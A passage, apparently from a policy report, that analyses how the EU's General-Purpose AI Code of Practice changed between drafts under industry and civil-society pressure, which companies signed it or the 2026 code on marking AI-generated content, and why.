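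The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In 2026 Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries related to AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding applications, and the gap between the AI Act and the code on energy reporting. None concerned the consultants, so Anjinho's office may have closed the case or never opened an inquiry. Neither outcome would settle whether the Commission had checked the consultants properly.

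### The 2026 code on marking AI-generated content

In September 2025 the AI Office called for participants to draw up another code, on the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The article requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, must label deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the Commission consulted on two drafts before publishing the final code on 10 June 2026.

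The AI Office again appointed independent experts, who wrote the text and revised it over three rounds of consultation. But the process was smaller, with six experts instead of 13, two working groups instead of four, and just over 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

Two of the changes answered complaints about the AI code. The European Commission published a full list of the working groups' participants. Such a list would have saved the writers' council a good deal of work in 2024. The Commission also invited all participants and observers to its thematic workshops on technical questions, and its account of the process mentions no workshops reserved for providers. Officials may still have met companies privately, but campaigners could at least hear and answer the technical arguments companies made in the workshops.

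Companies still had less than eight weeks between the final text and 2 August 2026, when the duties began to apply, though this was more than the three weeks they had with the AI code. To appear on the first list of signatories, they had to sign by 27 July. They signed on the condition that the Commission and the AI Board would find the code adequate, and both have since done so.

The AI Office also limited signatories' freedom to choose among commitments. Under the disinformation code, platforms can accept or decline each measure. The marking code has one section for providers and another for deployers, and an organisation must accept all the commitments in any section it signs (European Commission, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). A signatory can withdraw with a letter from a suitably senior executive.

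About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list later grew to 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and some organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. The deployers were more varied and included Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the EU's own Court of Auditors.

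The largest developers therefore accepted a code whose technical workshops had been open to their critics. This weakens the argument that providers will sign only if workshops are closed, but the two codes are not fully comparable. Marking content is a narrower task than assessing the risks of an advanced model, and several companies had already built tools for it. Google, for example, was promoting its own watermarking system, SynthID, to other firms.

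Google also had reservations. Massin (2026) warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that the rules added complexity while the technology was still developing, and that too many overlapping labels could confuse people.

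## What changed between the drafts of the AI code, and who had asked for it?

Large developers got much of what they wanted on discrimination, copyright checks and the publication of safety reports. But the chairs made outside evaluation the default for new models with systemic risk, which the developers' trade associations had opposed from the start. The chairs explained some of these changes in the drafts. For the rest, the best evidence comes from comparing what each side asked for with what it got.

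The table follows five subjects from the first draft in November 2024 to the final text in July 2025. "Stricter" means that a signatory has more to do, whether or not the change was a good idea.

| Subject | First to second draft | Second to third draft | Third draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Unclear: manipulation replaces disinformation, and some risks are only "for consideration" | Looser: discrimination leaves the mandatory list | Stricter: providers must examine risks to fundamental rights |
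| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Stricter: adds plausibility checks and random samples | Looser: asks only how web crawlers behaved | Looser: no measure on these datasets |
| Outside evaluation | Looser: required in two situations | Stricter: required unless the model is safe enough | Unclear: same default, with detailed exceptions |
| Publication of safety information | Looser: more redactions, and shorter documents may do | Looser: only "where necessary" | Unclear: names the documents but exempts some models |
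| Performance indicators | Stricter: adds the first examples | Looser: removes them all | No change |

In the second draft, the chairs replaced "signatories will" with "signatories commit to". Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, counted this among the concessions to industry. The measures in the final safety chapter went back to "Signatories will". It is hard to see what firms gained or lost from either change.

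### Large-scale, illegal discrimination

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't list them. A list in the code therefore determines which risks signatories have to examine even if they consider them unlikely.

The first draft covered discrimination only if it was large-scale and illegal. CDT, a digital rights group, wanted a broader description. It argued that "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect small minorities, and that "illegal" was too narrow because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to the new technology (CDT, 2024). The chairs kept both limits.

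In December 2024, the chairs and vice-chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Such discrimination could occur, for example, when many organisations use a model to make important decisions about people and it treats some groups unlawfully. The draft put other risks, including invasions of privacy and sexual images of children, on a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration".

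Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, that discrimination be added to the optional risks. The requests were in confidential papers to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. The two groups concluded that the competitors had coordinated their positions on minor details of the code. That is the most likely explanation, though both companies could have copied a paragraph from a trade association.

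By the third draft, of March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks "for potential consideration". According to the investigators, a provider had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. An official summary of the changes went further, describing the risks on this list as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

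Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested in a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen on 25 March. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, was the first to sign. The lawmakers wrote that they had never intended such tests to be voluntary. They called narrowing an agreed law through a code "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it "creates legal uncertainty". They also feared that a provider with extreme political views could use its model to distort elections if nobody had to test for this.

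In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society groups warned that if the list of risks was optional, a provider could refuse to tell European companies building on its model about any risk it had not selected. They also thought the code would become useless as a starting point for formal standards, which should tell a company where to begin looking. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another participant, commented that the draft requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" (CAIDP).

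The chairs had a legal argument for the change. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not fit this definition well, because an old and fairly weak model can also rank job applicants unfairly, perhaps more unfairly than a new one. It is easier to argue that only a very capable model could help someone carry out a sophisticated cyberattack.

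But Recital 110 of the same law gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) traced the optional list to a narrow reading that counts a risk as systemic only if advanced capabilities cause it. Both readings are defensible, since a recital only helps to interpret the articles, but the lawmakers who wrote the letter had taken part in negotiating the law.

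The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), specifies four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also list other possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they "will draw upon" include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and sexual images of children. They then analyse each risk on the list and decide whether it is systemic.

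Suppose recruiters in several countries rank job applicants with a new model that regularly places women below equally qualified men. Under the second draft, the provider would have had to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, decide what level of it was unacceptable and test the model. Under the third, the provider could have skipped these steps by concluding that the risk was not foreseeable or did not come from the model's advanced capabilities.

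The final text requires the provider to consider discrimination and to be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in its assessment. But the first "essential characteristic" on the code's checklist repeats the definition in Article 3(65), so the provider can still conclude that the risk is not systemic because older models have the same fault. In that case it does not have to run the tests.

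If the provider learned that its model had led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it would also have to report this as a serious incident within 15 days. In the second draft, the chairs had asked signatories to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and their examples left out fundamental rights. On this point, the final text is stricter than the version that Google and Microsoft had complained about.

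### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

EU copyright law allows companies to copy material for computer analysis if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not reserved that right. Many website owners express this reservation in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated crawlers should not visit. A developer that buys or downloads a dataset may not know whether whoever did the crawling respected these reservations.

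The first draft asked providers to undertake "reasonable copyright due diligence" before they made a contract for such a dataset, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the second draft, the chairs specified that a signatory had to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and the limits of any exception, and then consider whether those assurances were plausible. If it lacked good assurances, as would be common with datasets that anyone can download, it had to examine random samples. The chairs added that signatories would not have to check every work in a dataset.

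Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would require them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof. They were partly right about proof of compliance, since signatories would have had to document their checks. But they exaggerated the effect on the burden of proof. An author suing for infringement would still have had to prove the case in court, and the measures required signatories to make an effort, not to guarantee a result.

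The measure was much narrower in the third draft, which the European Commission published. Signatories would make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawlers that collected the material had followed robots.txt. Checking the supplier's website or asking the supplier would be enough, for example. The chairs had removed the plausibility check, the samples and the questions about lawful access.

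Corporate Europe Observatory described this as a change from due diligence to "reasonable efforts". The requirement did become weaker, but that phrase was already in the second draft's heading for the measure, and the first draft had also required only "reasonable" diligence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) identified the more important change, which was that a provider now had to find out how a crawler had behaved instead of whether a dataset complied with copyright law.

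The difference matters for a dataset like LibGen, an online library of 7.5 million pirated books, which Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. A signatory following the second draft would have found no credible assurance that the copies were lawful, and even a small sample would have turned up recent novels. It would have learned very little from the third draft's question, because people who scan books and upload them to a pirate library don't need a crawler, so there may be no robots.txt file to ignore. The group Open Future noted that downloading pirated books could fall outside this version of the code.

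The final copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets, so the code no longer specifies what a provider should check before training on a collection someone else assembled. A signatory's copyright policy still has to cover EU law as a whole, and using pirated books can still be illegal.

Rightsholders had wanted the code to be stricter on copyright. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had taken authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Her colleague Nina George wanted a list of every title used in training, because authors otherwise can't tell whether a developer has respected their refusal. The chairs never proposed such a list in the copyright measures, even in the stricter second draft.

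They also weakened some smaller promises on copyright in March 2025. A signatory no longer had to publish a summary of its copyright policy, though the chairs encouraged it to. It had to take reasonable measures to let rightsholders learn about its crawlers, but publishing the information became only one example of such a measure. "Best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing protected works became "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that it did so repeatedly.

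The investigators were wrong about one change. The third draft contained both a ban on using a model to infringe copyright and a promise to make reasonable efforts, but they reported that the promise had replaced the ban. Signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, except for models under a free and open-source licence.

A few copyright measures became firmer. The second draft committed signatories to reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to protected material. Under the third, they "will not circumvent" technical barriers such as paywalls when they crawl the web, a commitment that is narrower but less open to dispute. The chairs also dropped an exemption that had allowed small companies not to accept complaints from rightsholders.

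### Who has to let outsiders test a model?

The first draft required third-party assessment, which the industry strongly disliked. The trade association CCIA argued in *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, that legislators had considered and rejected this idea when they negotiated the AI Act. It added that providers had the best expertise and that very few outside organisations could do the work in time.

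The chairs partly gave way in December. Under the second draft, a provider could release a model without using outside assessors if it had the expertise to assess the risks itself and could show that the model added none beyond those of models already on the market. A provider that looked in good faith for a qualified assessor and found none could rely on its own staff. The chairs explained that providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and considered the market for such assessments immature, while other participants wanted compulsory testing. They presented the new wording as a response to both groups.

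Caroli called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour. It may have been smaller than it looked, because providers would struggle to show that a model with new and possibly dangerous abilities added no risk. The most important models would therefore often have needed outside assessment anyway.

In March the chairs reversed the default, and the draft that the European Commission published committed providers to obtain independent external assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The final text keeps that default and sets a fairly exact test for the exemption. The provider must compare its model with one that it or another company has already assessed, or that was on the market before the code. The new model must not raise materially different risks, score higher on relevant benchmarks (unless the difference is negligible or harmless),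 or differ in any other way that would materially increase the risk.

A provider can still go ahead without outside evaluators if it can't find any. But it must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must give any evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

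The trade associations clearly lost on this point. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe cited external evaluations as its example of safety measures that were still "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". Developers were less united. Caroli noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the safety groups that these evaluations should be mandatory.

### What the public gets to see

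In the first draft, the chairs wanted providers to publish their model reports, which describe a model's risks and what the provider has done about them. Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to "extensive publication mandates". They warned that published details could help people misuse powerful systems and reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones.

The second draft still required signatories to publish their model reports and their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage risk in general. But signatories could now remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would harm the company more than it would benefit society. They could also use model cards or system cards, shorter descriptions that many developers already released with their models. The chairs wrote that they had eased the requirement after providers complained that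 it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

By the March draft, signatories had to publish information only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risks. The final text similarly requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary, leaving out whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one are exempt.

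The AI Office still receives the full, unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it, so the public lost more access than the regulator did. A signatory that considers publication unnecessary may now release nothing, and outsiders will find it hard to challenge that judgement without seeing the document. Journalists and academics can notice problems that officials miss, but they can only compare companies if all of them publish.

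Lawmakers objected again in July 2025, this time to last-minute removals from the code. The measure on third-party datasets was still in the March draft, so its removal fits the complaint. The rules on publication fit it less well, because participants had already seen the "where necessary" condition in March and could comment on it.

### The indicators that came and went

Performance indicators lasted the shortest time of the five. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced "preliminary examples" of them. Three months later, the chairs removed them all and told participants not to expect any in the final code. The chairs said they had instead sharpened the reporting commitments and, in the copyright section, moved the content of some indicators into the measures.

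Good indicators could have helped outsiders, just as the figures in the platforms' reports under the disinformation code let reviewers compare companies. Article 56 of the AI Act also mentions indicators, but only "as appropriate".

Many of the examples in the second draft, however, were not very good. One measured the percentage of commitments for which a provider's framework described a procedure, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target by writing a paragraph on each commitment. Other examples would have been more useful. Outside assessors were to get access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and providers were to publish model reports within five days of release. An outsider could easily have checked the five-day deadline.

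The final text kept or added some fixed time limits. Under the second draft, signatories had to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no set number of days. The final text gives them two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They must also keep records of incidents for at least five years, up from 12 months. A regulator may find these rules more useful than most of the percentages that were dropped.

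### The industry's case against the text

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper and warned that it threatened AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft also argued that its requirements went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". The US Chamber of Commerce and CCIA made the same complaint in public statements, and it should be judged on its merits even if it is self-interested.

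Although the code is voluntary, a company that does less than it sets out will have to explain why. If the chairs added something that legislators had voted down, a company that didn't follow it would still have to explain itself, even though no elected body had approved the addition. CCIA feared that the code would become an "undemocratic vehicle to circumvent the legislative process". Benifei and the other lawmakers made almost the same accusation four months later, when they thought the chairs had taken something out of the law.

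CCIA had a point about outside testing, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require anyone else to do so. The chairs relied on Recital 114, which leaves more room for external testing. The law also requires providers to have a copyright policy, and CCIA wanted the chairs to remove every measure that went beyond existing copyright rules.

Trade secrets were another reasonable concern. Heiber and Torres pointed out that the AI Office would hold extremely valuable information about many companies' models in one place, and they saw no adequate plan for protecting it. Anyone who stole it could learn how to copy an advanced model or get around its safeguards. The final text refers to the AI Act's confidentiality rules, which limit what officials may disclose but don't by themselves keep hackers out.

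Caroli, though generally sympathetic to the code, also thought some requirements in the second draft went too far. One was for companies to consider hiring more engineers and support staff for safety research, which she called "very intrusive" and thought only large companies could manage. Another seemed to make firms that build on a model evaluate it as rigorously as its developer, which the AI Act does not require. The second draft also increased reviews of the safety framework from once a year to every six months, and she thought this could cause trouble if missing a review could lead to a fine. The final text went back to every 12 months.

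CCIA was still dissatisfied in July. It wrote that the copyright section had "worsened" because of complaint procedures, requirements for search engines and vague processes for developing new ways to opt out of training. All three were less new than CCIA suggested, since earlier drafts had covered them in some form. CCIA also thought signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign, which is possible if the AI Office holds signatories to detailed promises and is slow to question other companies.

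The objection that a measure goes "beyond the AI Act" is a good one when the measure has no basis in the law, such as advice on hiring, but a poor one when the measure explains how to carry out a vague duty. A code that only repeated the law would give companies no new information. Under Article 56, the AI Office must aim for a code that covers "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the code should identify types of systemic risk and ways to manage them. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, also describe those duties as a minimum.

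### Did the firms cause the changes?

The change to the publication requirement is the easiest to explain, because the chairs wrote in the second draft that they had eased the requirement following feedback from providers. They also said they had clarified, because of providers' concerns, that model reports were due when a model went on the market and not before.

In March, the chairs said less about who had asked for the changes. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributed the improvements to feedback in general, and the chairs described their copyright section as "simplified and clearer". Neither explained why discrimination moved from one list to another. Kutterer and Karathanasis reported that the third draft was at least a month late partly because the chairs wanted to make it "legally robust", which suggests lawyers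 had a part in the changes.

The second draft showed signs of legal doubt even before Google and Microsoft responded to it. In a note inserted in that draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign, so it thought the list might belong in its own guidelines. This reasoning applied to the whole list, but the chairs moved only part of it.

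The definition of systemic risk had not changed between December and March either. The chairs had used it in December to choose their five risks, including discrimination, but they changed their minds about discrimination within three months. The reason could have been the companies' comments, legal advice, or legal advice prompted by those comments. The lobby papers went to member states, whose representatives met the chairs, but the two companies could also make their case directly, in writing and in the provider workshops. The companies very probably contributed to the change, though the chairs could have reached the same conclusion without them.

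The evidence that developers influenced the chairs is somewhat stronger for the measure on third-party datasets. No obvious legal obstacle forced the chairs to replace a question about copyright with one about robots.txt, and rightsholders had asked for the opposite. The companies had objected to the measure, and the chairs first cut it down and then removed it. Complaints from developers are the best explanation available, though the published drafts don't show which developers persuaded the chairs.

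Two successful requests are weak evidence of influence, however, because large companies ask for many things and would see some of them adopted even if the drafters ignored their requests. Other requests failed. CCIA did not get outside evaluation or the additional copyright measures removed. Both CCIA and the US Chamber opposed lighter rules for smaller companies, but the final text kept those rules, as the AI Act requires. The chairs also added deadlines for reporting incidents, which the companies are unlikely to have requested.

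The same caution applies to the critics' apparent successes. After the lawmakers and campaigners protested in March, fundamental rights returned to the risks that signatories must examine. Benifei had met AI Office officials on the day of the letter and came away optimistic. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, responded politely to the lawmakers' suggestions. The sequence of events is as much evidence that the lawmakers influenced the final draft as it is that Google and Microsoft influenced the third.

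A stricter rule is not always evidence against the firms' influence, because some rules are easy for them to meet. When providers objected to estimating the computing power of a training run in advance, the chairs replied that no company would start such an expensive project without an estimate. The chairs also accepted model cards partly because developers already published them. The final text defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best. This is close to what Edelman meant by legal endogeneity, although the code often sets the standard at "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

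Someone with access to the 690 written comments on the first two drafts could settle much of this by matching each request with its outcome. Until then, the best evidence may be how hard the companies pushed on each subject. A person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The check on datasets disappeared, while outside evaluation, which at least one leading developer supported, became generally required.

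This is roughly what one would expect from chairs who needed the companies' signatures and had to choose which concessions to make. Another civil society representative predicted it in the spring of 2025, saying that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

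## Why did most AI firms sign, and some refuse or sign in part?

Most of the large American and European developers signed the AI code in the summer of 2025, including several that had complained about it. The AI Act applied to them whether or not they signed, and signing was the easier way to show that they complied with it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. While the chairs were still drafting the code, any of these companies could bargain by hinting that it might not sign, because the Commission badly wanted their signatures.

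### Who is on the list

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on the first list of signatories, which the European Commission published on 1 August 2025. In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI. By September 2026 there were 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, American | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER |
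| Signed, other | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Large developers not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Eight small organisations, including Lawise and the Cyber Institute, disappeared from the list between April and September, and AI Studio Delta joined it. The Commission gives no reason on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have removed organisations that turned out not to develop models. No large developer joined or left in those months.

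Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are Chinese, but the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company with few European customers has less reason to care about a smooth relationship with the AI Office, which may explain why the three firms did not sign. This is a guess, and it isn't a complete explanation, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover rather than European sales alone.

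### The reasons they gave

OpenAI announced within days of the code's publication that it would sign. It saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Soon after Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign. Google's Kent Walker said Google would sign but warned that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as Chatham House reported. Anthropic probably had less to object to, since its chief executive had supported compulsory outside evaluation.

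A company could dislike the AI Act's timetable and still want the code. Mistral had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. When the Commission declined, Mistral was among the first to say it would sign the code.

Meta changed its public position twice. In February 2025, five months before the final text came out, it announced that it would not sign. In July, a day after publication, it was again undecided and wanted to study the contents, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. A week later it refused for good. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

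Kaplan's two main reasons were that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reports that, for support, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

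The letter is weak support for refusing to sign, because those businesses wanted to postpone the law. A company can want that and, like Mistral, still prefer the code to finding its own way to comply. Kaplan's complaint about scope was fair for a few measures, such as outside evaluation.

Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is harder to assess. The open question of "general validity" was no reason to refuse, because on the strictest reading the code would have bound Meta even without its signature. Refusing also creates some uncertainty, because Meta can't know in advance whether the AI Office will accept its alternative to the code. He may instead have meant the risk that the AI Office would hold a signatory to dozens of detailed promises and treat every lapse as a breach. LinkedIn had made a similar complaint about audits of the disinformation code.

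xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. This was an unusual choice, since the safety chapter is by far the longest and most demanding of the three. A company that already expects to test its models for dangerous abilities may nevertheless find it easier to accept than a copyright policy that authors could cite against it. By leaving out two chapters, xAI took on the job of proving by other means that it meets the law's duties on transparency and copyright. It attached no condition about what its rivals did, unlike TikTok under the disinformation code.

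### The lenient first year

In its Q&A on the final code, the Commission also promised signatories that if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Office would assume good faith and help them comply fully. The Commission warned that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce all the duties with fines.

The European Commission (2025) was slightly more cautious on its page about how to sign, where it wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. It gave the code's cybersecurity measures as an example of measures that take time to set up. Some patience was reasonable, since firms had only three weeks' notice.

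The offer was worth less than it seemed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the Commission could not take enforcement action against anyone, signatory or not, until August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whether or not the provider has signed. The promise therefore mattered mainly for new models released between August 2025 and August 2026, and for how the Commission would later treat shortcomings from that period. It was still useful to a company that releases several models a year.

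Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the news service MLex, told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that Commission officials had proposed a grace period in private meetings with model providers and acknowledged it only after the press found out. Until then, other participants in the drafting could not comment on it, although it affected how much the code would matter in its first year.

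Bertuzzi described the Commission's message to companies as a choice between a "good guys list" and a "bad guys list". He thought officials could start sending questions to companies that refused to sign as early as September 2025 and have a case ready when their enforcement powers took effect. Until then, they could only ask informally. He doubted that much would come of the threat, because the Commission had enforced its other digital laws gently.

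The year of patience ended when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk.

### Why the Commission wanted signatures

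When the EU negotiated the AI Act, its supporters hoped other countries would copy it. By 2025, many politicians in Brussels were more worried that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its own rules. A report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had listed the AI Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation, and governments were discussing whether to delay parts of it. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that signatures from AI companies were the Commission's best way to show that the law did not hinder innovation.

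The US government added to the pressure. Vice-President JD Vance attacked EU regulation of AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, and in April the US mission to the EU objected to the code in its letter to the Commission. When the list of signatories appeared in August, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US and EU had just reached a trade deal, but the US commerce secretary did not rule out further talks about what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies".

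If the US government wanted American companies to stay out, it largely failed. Eight of the 21 signatories on the September 2026 list are American, including most of the leading developers. US opposition probably made their signatures more valuable to the Commission, which could cite them as evidence that the companies themselves could accept the rules. But it also gave companies a political reason to refuse. Nemitz and Oueslati claimed that some American firms had shown support for their government by not signing.

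The pressure could also have affected the text. The April letter arrived while the chairs were making their last revisions, when the companies were also lobbying for changes. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the letter or the lobbying had more influence, and both may have asked for the same things.

### What a threat to refuse is worth

A simple model shows when such a threat works. Let *C* be the cost to a firm of following the code, *A* the cost of proving compliance another way, and *S* the expected cost of the closer scrutiny that non-signatories face. The firm signs if

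*C* ≤ *A* + *S*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *A* is 6 and *S* is 2, perhaps because the firm sees a one-in-five chance of an investigation that would cost it 10. The firm will then accept a code that costs up to 8. If it expects no enforcement, *S* is zero and its limit falls to 6. That limit assumes the firm means to comply with the law. If it thought nobody would ever check, it might spend less than 6 on compliance, and its limit would be lower still.

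Suppose the chairs want a code that costs the firm 9, and the firm says it won't sign. If the Commission doesn't need the signature, it can leave the text alone. The firm then pays 8 (6 for its own method and 2 for the scrutiny), and its threat has gained it nothing. If the Commission does need the signature, it will want the chairs to weaken the code until it costs the firm 8.

Only the firm knows its real costs, so it can do even better by exaggerating them. It might insist it could never accept a code costing more than 6. If the Commission believes this and wants the signature badly enough, the code shrinks by three units instead of one. Nemitz and Oueslati give an older example. Google once claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them.

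A credible fallback limits this. Suppose the Commission will impose common rules costing 10 if the firms bring the code down. A firm that is sure of this will accept any code costing up to 10. If it thinks the chance is only one in two, and otherwise expects its usual cost of 8, it will accept up to 9, so the chairs can keep their preferred text. But the fallback affects only a firm whose refusal would bring the code down. If enough others will sign for the code to survive, a firm that refuses on its own still faces a cost of only 8.

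The lenient first year also affects this calculation. If it saves the firm 1, a code that would otherwise cost 9 costs 8, and the firm signs without the chairs having to change the text. For the public, this leniency is a better concession than a weaker text because it ends after a year.

Meta's behaviour makes some sense in these terms. Its February announcement came before the final code existed, so it may have been an attempt to change the code, a signal to Washington, or both. As a bargaining move, it would have worked only if the Commission thought Meta might still change its mind, because there is no point in making concessions to a company that will refuse any text. In July, Meta did leave open the possibility of changing its mind. By then the text was final and other developers were starting to sign, so its refusal did much less damage than a joint refusal by several companies would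 have.

The model can't explain why Meta's decision differed from Google's. Meta may have expected higher costs from the code, weaker enforcement or a larger political reward for refusing, and any of these would have led to the same decision. The model also omits benefits such as a place on the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office in which signatories discuss how to apply the code.

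### Meta signs a different code

In July 2026, a year after refusing the AI code, Meta signed the newer EU code on marking AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, explained that the company had worked on labelling such content since February 2024 and that people needed tools to recognise it. He also warned against too many labels, much as Google had four days earlier.

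Meta signed the marking code without changing its mind about the AI code. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) notes that the two texts cover different duties, so a company can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. Meta was already doing some of what the marking code asks, so it had less to change in order to sign. Enforcement was also about to begin, whereas in July 2025 it had been more than a year away.

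PPC Land suggests that firms also have reason to sign the marking code because those outside it must convince separate authorities in different member states that their methods are good enough. That is a serious burden for many firms, but probably a smaller one for Meta. According to the Commission's notice on enforcement, the AI Office itself supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those that are part of very large platforms, and much of what Meta offers falls into one of these groups. The code's lower cost and the fact that enforcement was approaching seem better explanations, though Meta's statement doesn't show how much either mattered.

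xAI did not follow Meta's example. Its name was missing from the marking code's list when the European Commission updated it on 18 November 2026.

### Could the Commission have managed without the signatures?

In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati complained that officials had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success" and so let companies "steer and dilute" the text by threatening not to sign. They argued that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies, possibly in a stricter version, and use it as the official way to assess compliance.

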